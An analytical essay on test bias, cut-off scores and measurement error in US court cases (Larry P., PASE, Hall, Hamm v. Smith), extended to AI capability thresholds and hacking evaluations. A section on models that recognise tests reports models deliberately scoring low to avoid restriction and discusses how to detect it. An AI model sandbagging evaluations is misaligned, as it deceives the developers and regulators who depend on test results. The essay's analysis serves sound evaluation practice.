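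The state therefore had to show that the tests identified children who could not benefit from ordinary classes because of a disability, and did so for Black children in particular. It had no study showing this. The publishers had originally developed the tests on white children. David Wechsler, who wrote the most widely used one, had said in 1944 that its norms could not be used for Black Americans. Publishers later added Black children to the norm samples, but they changed few of the questions and never systematically compared how Black and white children answered each question.

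Peckham's reasoning about prediction was weaker. He relied partly on a study in which IQ scores correlated 0.25 with grades among 430 white children and 0.14 among 201 Black children. With samples that small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Another study found a larger gap, 0.46 against 0.20. Peckham concluded that the tests made more errors for Black children, but a lower correlation doesn't show that.

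Suppose predicted grades have a standard deviation of 5 points in one group and 3 in another, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points in both. The correlation between predicted and actual grades is then 0.45 in the first group and 0.29 in the second, even though the errors are equally large. Thorndike, testifying for the state, had mentioned a smaller spread of scores as part of the explanation for a lower correlation. Peckham quoted him as conceding that the tests predicted less well for Black children.

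The state still lost, because it had no evidence to support the way it used the tests. Peckham permanently banned California from using IQ tests to identify Black children for these classes or place them there without the court's approval. The state had already suspended the tests in 1975, and school officials testified that they could assess children adequately without them. But Peckham noted that Black children were still heavily overrepresented in the classes, so the tests were probably not the only cause.

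### PASE and the judge who read the questions

Nine months later, in *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (PASE) v. Hannon* (1980), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois upheld much the same tests. Black children made up 62 percent of Chicago's pupils and 82 percent of those in its equivalent classes. The imbalance was similar to California's. Black children were about 2.8 times as likely as white children to be in these classes in Chicago, and about three times as likely as all other children in California. The percentages make Chicago's imbalance look smaller because Black children were a much larger share of its pupils.

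Several of the same experts testified in both trials. Judge John Grady found none of the experts in his courtroom convincing enough to rely on, and thought some had started from a fixed idea instead of evidence. He read the tests himself, and printed and discussed their questions in his opinion. When he asked the dozen or so lawyers whether they had read the tests, some admitted they hadn't, and the rest said they hadn't read them recently.

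Only one of the parents' witnesses, the psychologist Robert Williams, tried to show bias in particular questions. Some of his criticisms persuaded Grady. Williams testified that many Black children from poor families answered the question "What does the stomach do?" with "It growls", which an examiner might mark wrong. But other examples, such as a question about a toy behind a sofa, were not on any of the tests in the case. Grady found eight questions on the two Wechsler tests and one on the Stanford–Binet biased or suspect, and concluded that so few questions would almost never change a child's placement.

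He also gave weight to the other steps in placing a child. A teacher had to notice a problem before anyone tested the child, and a psychologist and a staff conference had to agree on the placement. In a sample of Chicago records, 56 percent of the children with IQs of 65 to 69 ended up in the special classes. The two girls named in the suit had learning disabilities that psychologists had mistaken for low intelligence, and the parents' expert did not blame that mistake on racial bias in the questions.

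Grady was right to check what the witnesses told him, but reading a question cannot establish that it is fair. Finding item bias requires comparing the answers of Black and white children of equal ability, and sometimes a question that looks neutral turns out to be harder for one group. Grady also argued that Black children scored lower on every question, and that the test authors could hardly have made every question unfair by accident. That is a reasonable objection to explaining the whole gap by culturally loaded wording, but it is weaker against a cause that affects the whole test, such as how a child responds to being examined by a stranger.

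The two judges' most consequential disagreement was over who had the burden of proof. Peckham required the schools to show that the tests were valid for Black children, while Grady required the parents to show that the tests were unfair. Both complained that nobody had thoroughly compared Black and white children's answers to each question. Without that evidence, the side with the burden of proof lost, which was the schools in California and the parents in Illinois.

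### What happened to the California ban

An appeals court upheld Peckham's ban in 1984 but overturned his finding that California had discriminated intentionally, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Larry P. v. Riles*. In 1986 Peckham approved an agreement that extended the ban to all special education assessments of Black pupils. The ban was meant to protect Black children, but some Black parents wanted IQ tests to find out whether their children had learning disabilities. They sued because other parents could get the tests, and Peckham withdrew the extension in 1992.

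The original ban still applies. *Special Education Assessment of African American Students* (Calomese, 2022) sets out the state's current guidance, which the California Department of Education last reviewed in August 2026. Schools may not use IQ tests to place Black pupils in the old special classes or their "substantial equivalent". The old category no longer exists, and the court has never held a hearing to decide what its equivalent would be. Nobody has used the state's procedure for asking the court to approve a test. Schools must still use several kinds of evidence about every child, and any test must be valid for its purpose. More than 40 years later, Peckham's question about these tests is still unanswered, because the law stopped requiring the placement that raised it and nobody had a strong reason to pay for the study.

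### The Golden Rule settlement

The next dispute produced a statistical rule for choosing test questions. In 1976, the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed Illinois's licensing exam for insurance agents sued the state's insurance director and ETS, which wrote the exam. The parties settled in 1984, before trial. *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) reported that the agreement was to last seven years and that ETS admitted no wrongdoing.

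ETS agreed to divide the questions on each topic into two classes. A question went into the preferred class if at least 40 percent of Black test-takers, of white test-takers and of all test-takers answered it correctly, and if the rates for Black and white test-takers differed by no more than 15 percentage points. The exact rule allowed for sampling error. Within each topic, ETS would use preferred questions first, beginning with those with the smallest gaps. It would also publish results by race every year.

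Linn and Drasgow (1987), in *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction*, applied the procedure to SAT questions. They concluded that it was ineffective at finding biased questions and could make a test less reliable and less valid. The two groups from the hiring example show how this can happen. Here are three possible questions, again with the test result as the measure of ability:

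| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: correct among those who pass / fail | 90% / 30% | 60% / 55% | 100% / 90% |
| Group B: correct among those who pass / fail | 90% / 30% | 60% / 55% | 95% / 80% |
| Overall correct, A and B | 66% and 42% | 58% and 56% | 96% and 83% |
| Gap | 24 points | 2 points | 13 points |
| Item bias | no | no | yes |
| Preferred under the rule | no | yes | yes |

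Question 1 is unbiased and separates strong applicants from weak ones very well, but the rule puts it in the second class. ETS would choose question 2 first, although it hardly measures anything. Question 3 is harder for people in group B than for equally able people in group A, but it is so easy that the gap stays under 15 points.

The settlement's main defenders had worked for the insurance company. Martin Shapiro was its consultant, and Michael Slutsky and Richard Watt were partners in the law firm that represented it. Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, argue that the usual check for item bias has a worse flaw, because it compares each question with the rest of the test. If the whole test is biased, the check removes the questions that don't share the bias and leaves the rest.

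They also point out that test writers prefer questions that correlate strongly with the total score. Suppose 20 of a test's 100 questions favour one group, while the groups do equally well on the other 80. The biased questions can correlate better with the total, because they reflect both ability and group membership. A test writer who keeps choosing questions by that correlation would make each new version more biased.

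Shapiro and colleagues object that Linn and Drasgow assumed a difference in ability between Black and white test-takers that nobody could demonstrate. If the groups in the table were equally able, a 24-point gap would be good evidence that question 1 is biased. But the settlement's rule also depends on an assumption, because a small gap is a sign of fairness only if the groups are about equally well prepared. An insurance exam tests knowledge that people acquire by studying, so the groups may well differ in preparation.

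The defenders' most practical argument is that if two questions cover the same topic equally well, nobody has a good reason to use the one with the larger gap. ETS applied the rule separately to each topic, so it could not drop a difficult subject altogether. The rule is a sound way to break ties, but "equally well" has to include how well each question separates people who know the subject from people who don't, and question 2 fails that condition.

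The published results allow only a weak test of the rule. In 1985, before ETS introduced the new exams, 83 percent of white and 59 percent of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam. On the accident and health exam, 74 percent of white and 41 percent of Black candidates passed. Shapiro and colleagues report that by 1987 Black pass rates had risen by more than chance would explain, while white rates had barely changed. Answers to individual questions also correlated with total scores about as well as before.

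That counts against the prediction that quality would collapse. But different people took the exam in the two years, and the analysis could adjust for their level of education but not for how well they had prepared. ETS also seems to have given the rule lower priority than its usual requirements, including a fixed mix of easy and hard questions. The results therefore reflect a weakened version of the rule, which may be why the damage Linn and Drasgow feared did not appear.

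Reporting results by race was probably the settlement's most useful part. ETS had collected no results by race for the Illinois exam between 1975 and the settlement, so neither it nor the state could check for bias. Federal guidelines treat a group's pass rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of disparate impact. In 1985 the ratios were below that threshold, at 0.71 for life insurance and 0.55 for accident and health.

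### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Another way to close such a gap is to adjust the scores. From 1981 the U.S. Employment Service ranked job applicants within their own racial or ethnic group on a general aptitude test, which resembles Thorndike's idea of using different cut-offs for different groups. A panel of scientists reviewed the practice in 1989, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The act also wrote disparate impact into law, so employers still had to justify tests that excluded many more members of one group, but they could no longer fix the imbalance by adjusting scores.

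Since 2025, the federal government has largely stopped enforcing that duty. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to start removing the concept from their regulations. According to the order, the threat of such cases pushes employers to hire by race to avoid being sued. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on hiring, told its staff to close its open disparate-impact complaints. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against unintentional discrimination by organisations that receive federal money.

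The order's argument has some basis, since an employer without a good validity study may find it cheaper to balance its hiring than to defend a test in court. But *Griggs* also gave employers a reason to do such studies, and that reason weakens when the government stops asking for them. Duke Power introduced its tests on the day open discrimination became illegal, and two courts still found no proof that it intended to discriminate.

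Workers can still sue their employers, because a president cannot repeal a statute. Parents have fewer options, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under the federal rules on unintentional discrimination in funded programmes. Enforcement therefore depends on the agencies that are now abandoning those rules. Special education law separately requires tests to be valid for the purpose for which schools use them, whether or not the results differ by race, so this part of the argument in *Larry P.* does not depend on disparate impact.

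### What the judges needed from the experts

Both IQ trials had plenty of expert testimony, but little of it addressed the decision schools were making. Peckham wanted to know how well the tests worked for Black elementary school pupils who scored two to three standard deviations below average. Most of the research the state cited covered white or mixed groups, or older students applying to college. Grady wanted evidence about individual test questions, but only one witness offered any, and only for a few of them.

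A useful study would have taken a few hundred Black and white children with low scores, had specialists assess them thoroughly without seeing those scores, and checked how often the specialists' assessments matched the test results. It could also have compared how Black and white children of similar ability answered each question. The specialists might have been biased too, and the two sides would certainly have argued about that, but they would have had evidence on whether the test was biased.

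The experts could also have told the judges more clearly which disagreements research could settle. Data can show whether a test predicts equally well for two groups, but not whether a school should accept more wrong placements to miss fewer children who need help. When a witness answers both questions at once by calling a test "biased" or "fair", a judge can't tell how much of the opinion is evidence.

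### AI tests that trigger legal duties

Test results can now also affect an AI company's legal duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have to evaluate and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators may assess with benchmarks among other tools. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the developer can present evidence that the model does not pose a systemic risk. This works rather like *Griggs*, in that a crude number triggers the duty and the organisation with the best access to the evidence has to respond.

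Benchmarks need the kind of scrutiny that Peckham gave IQ tests. Suppose a regulator wants extra security for any model that could break into company networks, and sets the threshold using a general ability score like the one CAISI calculated for DeepSeek V4, in which hacking is only one of five fields. Such a score may be good for comparing models overall, but a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking could score above the threshold, while a specialised hacking model could score below it. The regulator would be measuring the model in the abstract, as Duke Power measured its workers, rather than testing whether it can break into networks.

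Evaluators could validate a hacking benchmark for this use by having models with a range of scores attack realistic, defended networks in a sealed environment. If models with higher scores carried out more successful attacks, the regulator would have evidence for using the benchmark and could look for the score at which attacks begin to succeed. The evaluators would also have to check that the relationship holds for different kinds of models.

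Cleary's definition is useful here. Suppose two companies' models both score 50 percent on the benchmark, but one company's models succeed in 10 percent of the realistic attacks and the other's in 30 percent. A single prediction of 20 percent would overstate the danger from the first company's models and understate the danger from the second's. The difference could arise if the second company's models had worse software tools during the benchmark than attackers would give them. Thorndike's definition has no obvious use here, because companies have no claim to a proportional share of the models that escape regulation.

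AI evaluators have one advantage over the people who write licensing exams. Someone who fails an insurance exam never sells insurance, so nobody finds out whether they would have done it competently. An evaluator can still test a model that its developer has decided not to release, if the developer allows it. But a simulated network is only a substitute for a real one, and for some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, nobody can safely run a realistic test. For those dangers, regulators will have to rely on experts' judgement of whether the test tasks resemble the real ones, as licensing boards do.

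Legislators should also decide in advance which side loses if no validation study exists. If a regulator has to prove that a benchmark is valid before imposing any duty, a developer can benefit from withholding the model needed for the study. If the developer has to prove that a high score is misleading, it has a reason to provide access, but a small company may be unable to afford the study. A reasonable compromise would let regulators impose light duties, such as reporting and further testing, based on a plausible benchmark, but require direct evidence of validity before they could block a release because of a score.

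## Cut-off scores and measurement error

A test can be valid for its purpose and still give the same person 69 one week and 72 the next. That difference hardly matters to a teacher who wants a rough idea of how a child is doing, but it matters a great deal when a law treats people who score 70 differently from people who score 71, because luck then decides some cases. American courts have struggled with this since 2002, when an IQ of about 70 became part of the criteria for whether a person could be executed or only imprisoned.

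### The standard error of measurement

Psychologists describe an observed score *X* as the sum of a true score *T* and a random error *E*. The true score is the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the test, if they could forget it each time. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variances add up:

$$SD_X^2 = SD_T^2 + SD_E^2$$

Reliability, *r*, is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores, so errors make up the remaining 1 − *r*. The standard error of measurement (SEM), which is the typical size of an error, is therefore

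$$SEM = SD_E = SD_X\sqrt{1 - r}$$

IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a test with a reliability of 0.972 has a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 15 × √0.028, or about 2.5 points. An interval of two SEMs on either side of the score contains the true score about 95 percent of the time. For a score of 71, that interval is 66 to 76.

Even on a test this reliable, someone with a true score of 69 would score 71 or higher about 27 percent of the time. A state that used one test and a strict cut-off of 70 would misclassify more than a quarter of such people.

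### Atkins and Hall

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that executing a person with intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment. The Court mostly left the definition to the states. They generally require an IQ of about 70 or below, which is two standard deviations below the average, serious difficulties in everyday life (deficits in adaptive functioning), and signs of both before adulthood.

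Daryl Atkins scored 59 on an IQ test, and later scored 74 and 76. In 2005 a Virginia jury decided that he was not intellectually disabled. He escaped execution only because a judge found that prosecutors had withheld evidence.

Florida's courts did not let a prisoner present other evidence of intellectual disability unless he had scored 70 or below on an IQ test. Freddie Lee Hall's admissible scores ran from 71 to 80, although his teachers had repeatedly described him as intellectually disabled. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down this rule 5–4. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the people who design IQ tests have long read a score as a range, and that a state relying on the tests must do the same. If the range reaches 70, the prisoner must be allowed to present evidence about his daily life. Florida's supreme court found Hall intellectually disabled in 2016, and he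 received a life sentence.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent pointed out that the SEM differs between tests. On Hall's most recent test it was 2.16, so Kennedy's five-point margin was more than two SEMs. Alito also objected that a prisoner must prove he is more likely than not disabled, whereas a score of 74 with an SEM of 2 leaves only about a 2.5 percent chance that the true score is 70 or lower. For a score of 71 with an SEM of 2.5, the same arithmetic gives 34 percent, still less than half.

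Alito's arithmetic is right, but Kennedy had said only that a score of 71 can't end the inquiry, not that it proves disability. Alito's objection is stronger at the next stage, when a judge has to decide how much evidence about how a defendant handles shopping and bank accounts can outweigh the scores.

How much doubt should be enough also depends on which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the probability that a prisoner is disabled, and suppose that wrongly executing him is *k* times as bad as wrongly sparing him. The expected harm is *kp* from executing him and 1 − *p* from sparing him, and the two are equal at

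$$p = \frac{1}{k + 1}$$

Someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad should spare him only if *p* is above 50 percent, but for someone who considers a wrongful execution nine times worse, the threshold falls to 10 percent. Psychologists can help estimate *p*, but choosing *k* is a moral judgement.

### Hamm v. Smith and five IQ scores

Joseph Smith, whom Alabama sentenced to death for a 1997 murder, had five IQ scores. He scored 75 and 74 at school, 72 in 1998, and later 74 when tested by the state's expert and 78 when tested by his own. Alabama requires proof of an IQ of 70 or below to establish intellectual disability. A federal judge called Smith's case close, considered evidence about his schooling and daily life, and ruled that he was intellectually disabled.

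The Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should combine several IQ scores, but it dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), on 21 May without answering the question. The dismissal left the lower court's ruling in place and effectively spared Smith from execution, as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner's life* (2026) reported.

Alito, writing for four dissenters on this point, considered several methods sound, such as calculating a composite score, taking the median, or letting an expert judge where the scores cluster. Alabama also suggested using the average or the highest score. An appeals court had at first used the bottom of the range around Smith's lowest score. Alito showed that this was a poor estimate, because values at the edge of a range are less likely than those in the middle.

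A composite is lower than the average of Smith's scores, because fewer people score this badly on five tests than on one. If *k* tests have an average score of *M* and any two of them correlate *ρ*, the composite is

$$100 + \frac{M - 100}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}}$$

Nobody presented this calculation at Smith's hearing. Assuming an SEM of 2.5 for each test and independent errors, the methods give:

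| Method | Smith's IQ | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range around the lowest score | 69 | |
| Composite, if the tests correlate 0.8 | 72.3 | 69.9 to 74.7 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate 0.9 | 73.5 | 71.2 to 75.8 |
| Median | 74 | |
| Average | 74.6 | |
| Highest score | 78 | |

Alito would let a court reject a prisoner's claim if the composite score's entire range is above 70. Under that rule, Smith's execution could depend on whether the tests correlate at 0.8 or 0.9.

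Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the dismissal, noted that none of the experts, including Alabama's, had combined the scores by any of these methods. They had looked at all the evidence and used their clinical judgement. Alito answered that without a rule, a prisoner's life depends on which expert the judge believes, and the lower courts had admitted that this had largely happened. He was right about that, but as Sotomayor observed, letting an expert decide where scores cluster has the same weakness.

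Agreement between experts doesn't always settle a case either. In June, the Court declined to hear the appeal of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner whom experts for both the defence and the state had concluded was ineligible for execution. He will probably be executed anyway, according to *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* (Totenberg, 2026).

### Correcting for old norms

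Combining scores only reduces errors that are independent of one another, and outdated norms push every score in the same direction. Because of the Flynn effect, a test whose norms are 20 years old gives people a higher IQ than a new one would. Defence lawyers therefore ask courts to subtract 0.3 points for each year since the publisher tested the norm sample. On the 20-year-old test, a score of 74 would become 68.

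The best argument for subtracting is that the legal definition refers to people two standard deviations below average, and the relevant average is that of people living now. Courts therefore don't need to know whether later generations are really more intelligent. The main argument against it is that 0.3 is an average across many studies, and the right figure may be different for one test or for people with low scores. In a 2014 review, Lisa Trahan and colleagues found gains of about 2.3 points per decade overall and 2.9 for the main modern tests, which would lower the 74 to 69.4 or 68.2.

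Courts disagree about whether to correct scores for old norms. In 2005, a federal appeals court told a trial judge in Virginia to consider the correction, while Kentucky's supreme court refused it because the state's law sets the cut-off at 70 without mentioning adjustments. In 2014, Texas's highest criminal court let judges treat old norms as a reason to doubt a score but not to change it. Refusing the correction leaves in an error whose direction is known, so it isn't a neutral choice. But once courts accept adjustments, each side looks for ones that help its case. Some prosecution experts have added points to the scores of Black and Hispanic prisoners, a practice California banned in 2020.

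### Scoring low on purpose

Someone facing execution has a reason to do badly on an IQ test. Psychologists look for deliberate failure with effort tests, which seem hard but are easy. In the Test of Memory Malingering, an examiner shows 50 simple drawings, then pairs each with a new one and asks which of the two the person saw before. Someone who guesses gets about 25 right. Even people with fairly serious memory problems usually get 45 or more, so examiners take a lower score as a sign of poor effort. A score of 17 or less is much stronger evidence, because guessing produces a score that low less than 2 percent of the time. The person probably recognised the right answers and avoided them.

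Most people who fake are not that careless, so the result usually depends on the cut-off of 45, which misclassifies some people. In small studies of people with intellectual disability who had no reason to fake, the share who scored below it has ranged from about 5 to about 40 percent. Suppose 20 of 100 prisoners are faking and 16 of them fail the test. If 30 percent of the 80 honest prisoners (24 people) also fail, only 16 of the 40 who fail are faking. If 5 percent of the honest prisoners (4 people) fail, 16 of the 20 who fail are faking.

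In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled in *Moore v. Texas* that a court can't ignore the lower part of a score's range just because the prisoner had a motive to do badly. Scores from before the crime are better evidence than a suspected motive. Smith averaged 74.5 at school, when he had no reason to fail, and 74.7 on the three tests he took after the murder, so there is no sign that he was faking.

### What crossing OpenAI's threshold meant

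AI companies also set cut-offs in their safety frameworks. These are called capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger precautions. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking, its highest level, if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

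Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. That is a much lower standard of proof than Alito wanted for prisoners. The lower standard makes sense if missing a dangerous model is far worse than restricting a harmless one.

OpenAI released Astra despite the rating, after training it to refuse more hacking requests. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts that looked risky, OpenAI made the model more cautious and extended its monitoring. The model's safety therefore depended more on these safeguards once it crossed the threshold, yet it still failed to refuse about one request in twelve in OpenAI's own tests.

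Outside evidence about the ability itself came in December from *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers had reviewed its security and had not planted a way in. AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring ability rather than the safety of the public product.

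GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

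Chance is not a serious explanation for 12 successes out of 12. If the model's true success rate were 78 percent, it would get a perfect result only 5 percent of the time:

$$0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$$

The true rate on this network is therefore probably higher than that. But 12 runs on one network are like giving Smith the same IQ test 12 times. They show how much the result varies from run to run, not how well the model would do on another network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results are strong evidence that the Astra models can do something GPT-5.6 Sol could not, but weaker evidence that they could do it to a company with alert defenders.

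### Borderline AI scores

Earlier hacking results resembled the IQ cases much more closely. AISI had models attack a simpler network, The Last Ones, in a 32-step exercise. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded six times in ten, while the earlier version succeeded three times. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead about 18 percent of the time. The newer version also solved an industrial control network that no earlier model had solved, which is better evidence of progress.

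OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts according to the same article, but in two of ten according to an earlier report by gentic.news. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeded in at least three of ten attempts, whether GPT-5.5 needed them would have depended on one attempt. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent would meet that threshold about a third of the time.

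AISI sometimes says that a gap between scores is too small to interpret. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent on the institute's hardest set of short hacking puzzles. According to the article, AISI described the difference as within the margin of error, though the headline still put GPT-5.5 ahead.

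OpenAI defines its Critical threshold with words such as "many" and "hardened" rather than a numerical cut-off, and it decides whether those words apply to its own models. The Astra rating is fairly credible because it obliged OpenAI to take burdensome precautions, though the rating is also advertising for a powerful product. Outsiders will have more reason to doubt OpenAI when it places a model just below the threshold.

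### Models that recognise tests

A developer that wants to release a model quickly benefits from a low score on a dangerous ability, as a prisoner does from a low IQ score. A weak test setup or a small computing budget can be enough to lower the score without any cheating. The model may also lower its own score. Since 2025, several research groups and AI companies have reported that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. In experiments, some models have deliberately done badly after reading that a high score would lead their developers to restrict them. There is much less evidence about how often this happens in real evaluations.

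Evaluators can use some of the same checks as psychologists. A model that scores worse than chance on multiple-choice questions can probably identify the right answers. Evaluators can also train a copy of the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, which is impossible with a prisoner. The error rates of these checks are hard to estimate. Psychologists often test theirs on volunteers who are asked to fake an impairment, and AI researchers similarly train models to hide an ability and then look for it. But a volunteer has less at stake than a prisoner, and a model that started hiding an ability for some other reason might do it differently.

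Alito argued that high IQ scores are more informative than low ones, because many things can push a score below a person's ability and few can push it above. This applies even more to hacking tests. A model can fail because of poor tools or poor effort, but it can't break into a network 12 times by accident. The exceptions are cheating, prior knowledge of the answers and mistakes such as the head start in Zero Energy, so evaluators have to check how a model succeeded.

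### Legal remedies for AI thresholds

Kennedy's demand that states take error into account would be easy to apply to AI. A model that fails 12 runs out of 12 could still have a true success rate of up to 22 percent, at the same level of confidence as before. To show that the rate is below 10 percent, an evaluator would need 29 failures in a row. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test until the result is precise enough. Evaluators should fix the stopping rule before they start, because someone who can stop whenever the result looks good will get more good results.

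A company also needs several kinds of test, preferably with different weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on the ExploitBench benchmark, but only 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Averaging these scores would mean very little. The rebuilt version is probably the better guide to attacks on unknown flaws, because the model is less likely to have seen the answers.

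The company then needs a rule for combining the results. Because OpenAI's definition of Critical requires only one of two abilities, it works like Alabama's suggestion of using the highest score. Using the highest score is reasonable when low scores are untrustworthy and a miss would do serious harm, but it produces more false alarms as the number of tests grows. With five independent tests that each raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 percent. A single high score should therefore lead to temporary precautions rather than a permanent ban, and to a closer look, much as a score of 71 now does in Florida.

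The company should publish this rule before it tests the model. Alabama never asked the trial judge to combine Smith's scores by a particular method. By the time it proposed several to the Supreme Court, anyone could work out what each would mean for Smith.

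## Access to test questions and raw data

If a company publishes its rule for combining test scores, outsiders can check the arithmetic, but they need to see the test itself to find bad questions or wrong answer keys. Yet a test becomes less useful as more people see it, because some will learn the answers. American courts and legislatures have tried to balance these concerns since the 1970s. This is harder for AI, because a model can learn from much of the public internet.

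### Detroit Edison's aptitude tests

In 1971, ten workers at a Detroit Edison power plant applied for six jobs looking after the plant's instruments. None got an acceptable score on the company's aptitude tests, so the jobs went to people from outside their bargaining unit. Their union challenged the decision and asked for the questions, the answer sheets and each worker's score. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the company handed over its validity studies and later some sample questions and the scores without names. It refused to hand over the test itself, because the test only worked on people who had not prepared for it. It offered to show the questions and answer sheets to a psychologist of the union's choice, but the union did not want to hire an outsider for what it considered ordinary grievance work.

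The Court ruled for the company in *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979). The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, had ordered the company to give the questions directly to the union, provided the union kept them from employees. Five of the nine justices thought this too risky, partly because a court might have no power to punish the union for a leak. Six agreed that the company could withhold named scores unless the workers consented. Justice Byron White, dissenting, wrote that the cost of a psychologist might discourage a union from asking, and that a union might miss signs of bias without names.

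Without seeing the full test, an arbitrator had already concluded from the company's own statistics that the pass mark of 10.3 was too high, because some people who scored lower would probably do the job well. Three of the ten workers had scored between 9.3 and 10.3. The company had to consider their other qualifications, and it promoted one of them.

### New York's truth-in-testing law

New York's legislature took the opposite approach in 1979 with a "truth-in-testing" law for college and professional admissions tests. Within 30 days of releasing scores, a testing company had to file the questions and answers with the state as public records. Test-takers could also buy a copy of the questions and their own answers. The companies lobbied against the law, but several then adopted similar rules nationwide, including the College Board, which owns the SAT (Walsh, 1990, *New York Test-Disclosure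 Law Illegal, Judge Rules*).

About 6 percent of SAT takers paid the $10 fee to see their test, and the College Board said that most of them were high scorers from affluent families. According to the campaign group FairTest, there had been hundreds of challenges nationwide by 1990, of which about a dozen succeeded and four led to rescoring. Affluent students may well have got more practice from the old questions, but when one of them found an error, everyone who had taken the test benefited from the correction.

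The Association of American Medical Colleges sued to block a state law that would have made it disclose its admissions test, the MCAT. It argued that disclosure would force it to write an expensive new test each time and would eventually use up the supply of good questions. In 1990 a federal judge ruled that the law conflicted with the association's copyright. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed that ruling in *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo* (1991), because an expert for the state had testified that test makers might be able to reuse published questions. For example, if 10,000 old questions are public and a student memorises the answers to 200 of them, a 100-question test drawn from that pool will contain only about two of those 200.

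Other test makers sued in 1990, arguing that the law limited how often they could offer tests in New York. A consumer advocate answered that they had cut the dates themselves to punish the state, according to Education Week's *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law* (1990). As part of a temporary compromise, the test makers offered extra dates on which the questions would stay secret (vLex's *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Pataki*).

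The law now requires only partial disclosure. In the version on FindLaw, the College Board must release four SATs in a year with seven or more regular test dates, and the medical colleges must release one MCAT every four years. Test companies must also keep a file of challenges to released questions, along with their replies, and show it to anyone who asks.

### The pyramid question

The College Board also began disclosing the PSAT, a shorter test made up of old SAT questions, as a former insider recalled in The Harvard Crimson. Question 44 of the October 1980 test, which Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT* reproduces, described two pyramids, one with a triangular base and one with a square base, whose triangular faces were all equilateral and the same size. Students had to work out how many exposed faces the new solid would have if a triangular face of one pyramid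 were placed exactly on a triangular face of the other. ETS, which wrote the test, expected the answer seven, because the pyramids have nine faces in total and the two that touch are no longer exposed.

Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, answered five, and built a model to prove it after ETS marked him wrong (Time's *Crumbling the Pyramids*). Neighbouring faces of the triangular pyramid meet at an angle of about 70.5 degrees, and neighbouring triangles on the square one meet at about 109.5 degrees. Exactly,

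$$\arccos\tfrac{1}{3} + \arccos\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 180^\circ$$

In two places, therefore, a face of one pyramid lies in the same plane as the adjoining face of the other. Each pair forms a single flat face, so the combined solid has five faces.

ETS accepted Lowen's answer in 1981 and raised almost 250,000 of the 830,000 scores, at a cost of $110,000, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer*. A Harvard graduate student then showed that eight was also a defensible answer, if one pyramid went inside the other. ETS agreed but refused to change the scores again. The next year, three New York students separately found an SAT question with no correct option, and the College Board began rescoring 300,000 tests (Education Week, *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again*, 1982).

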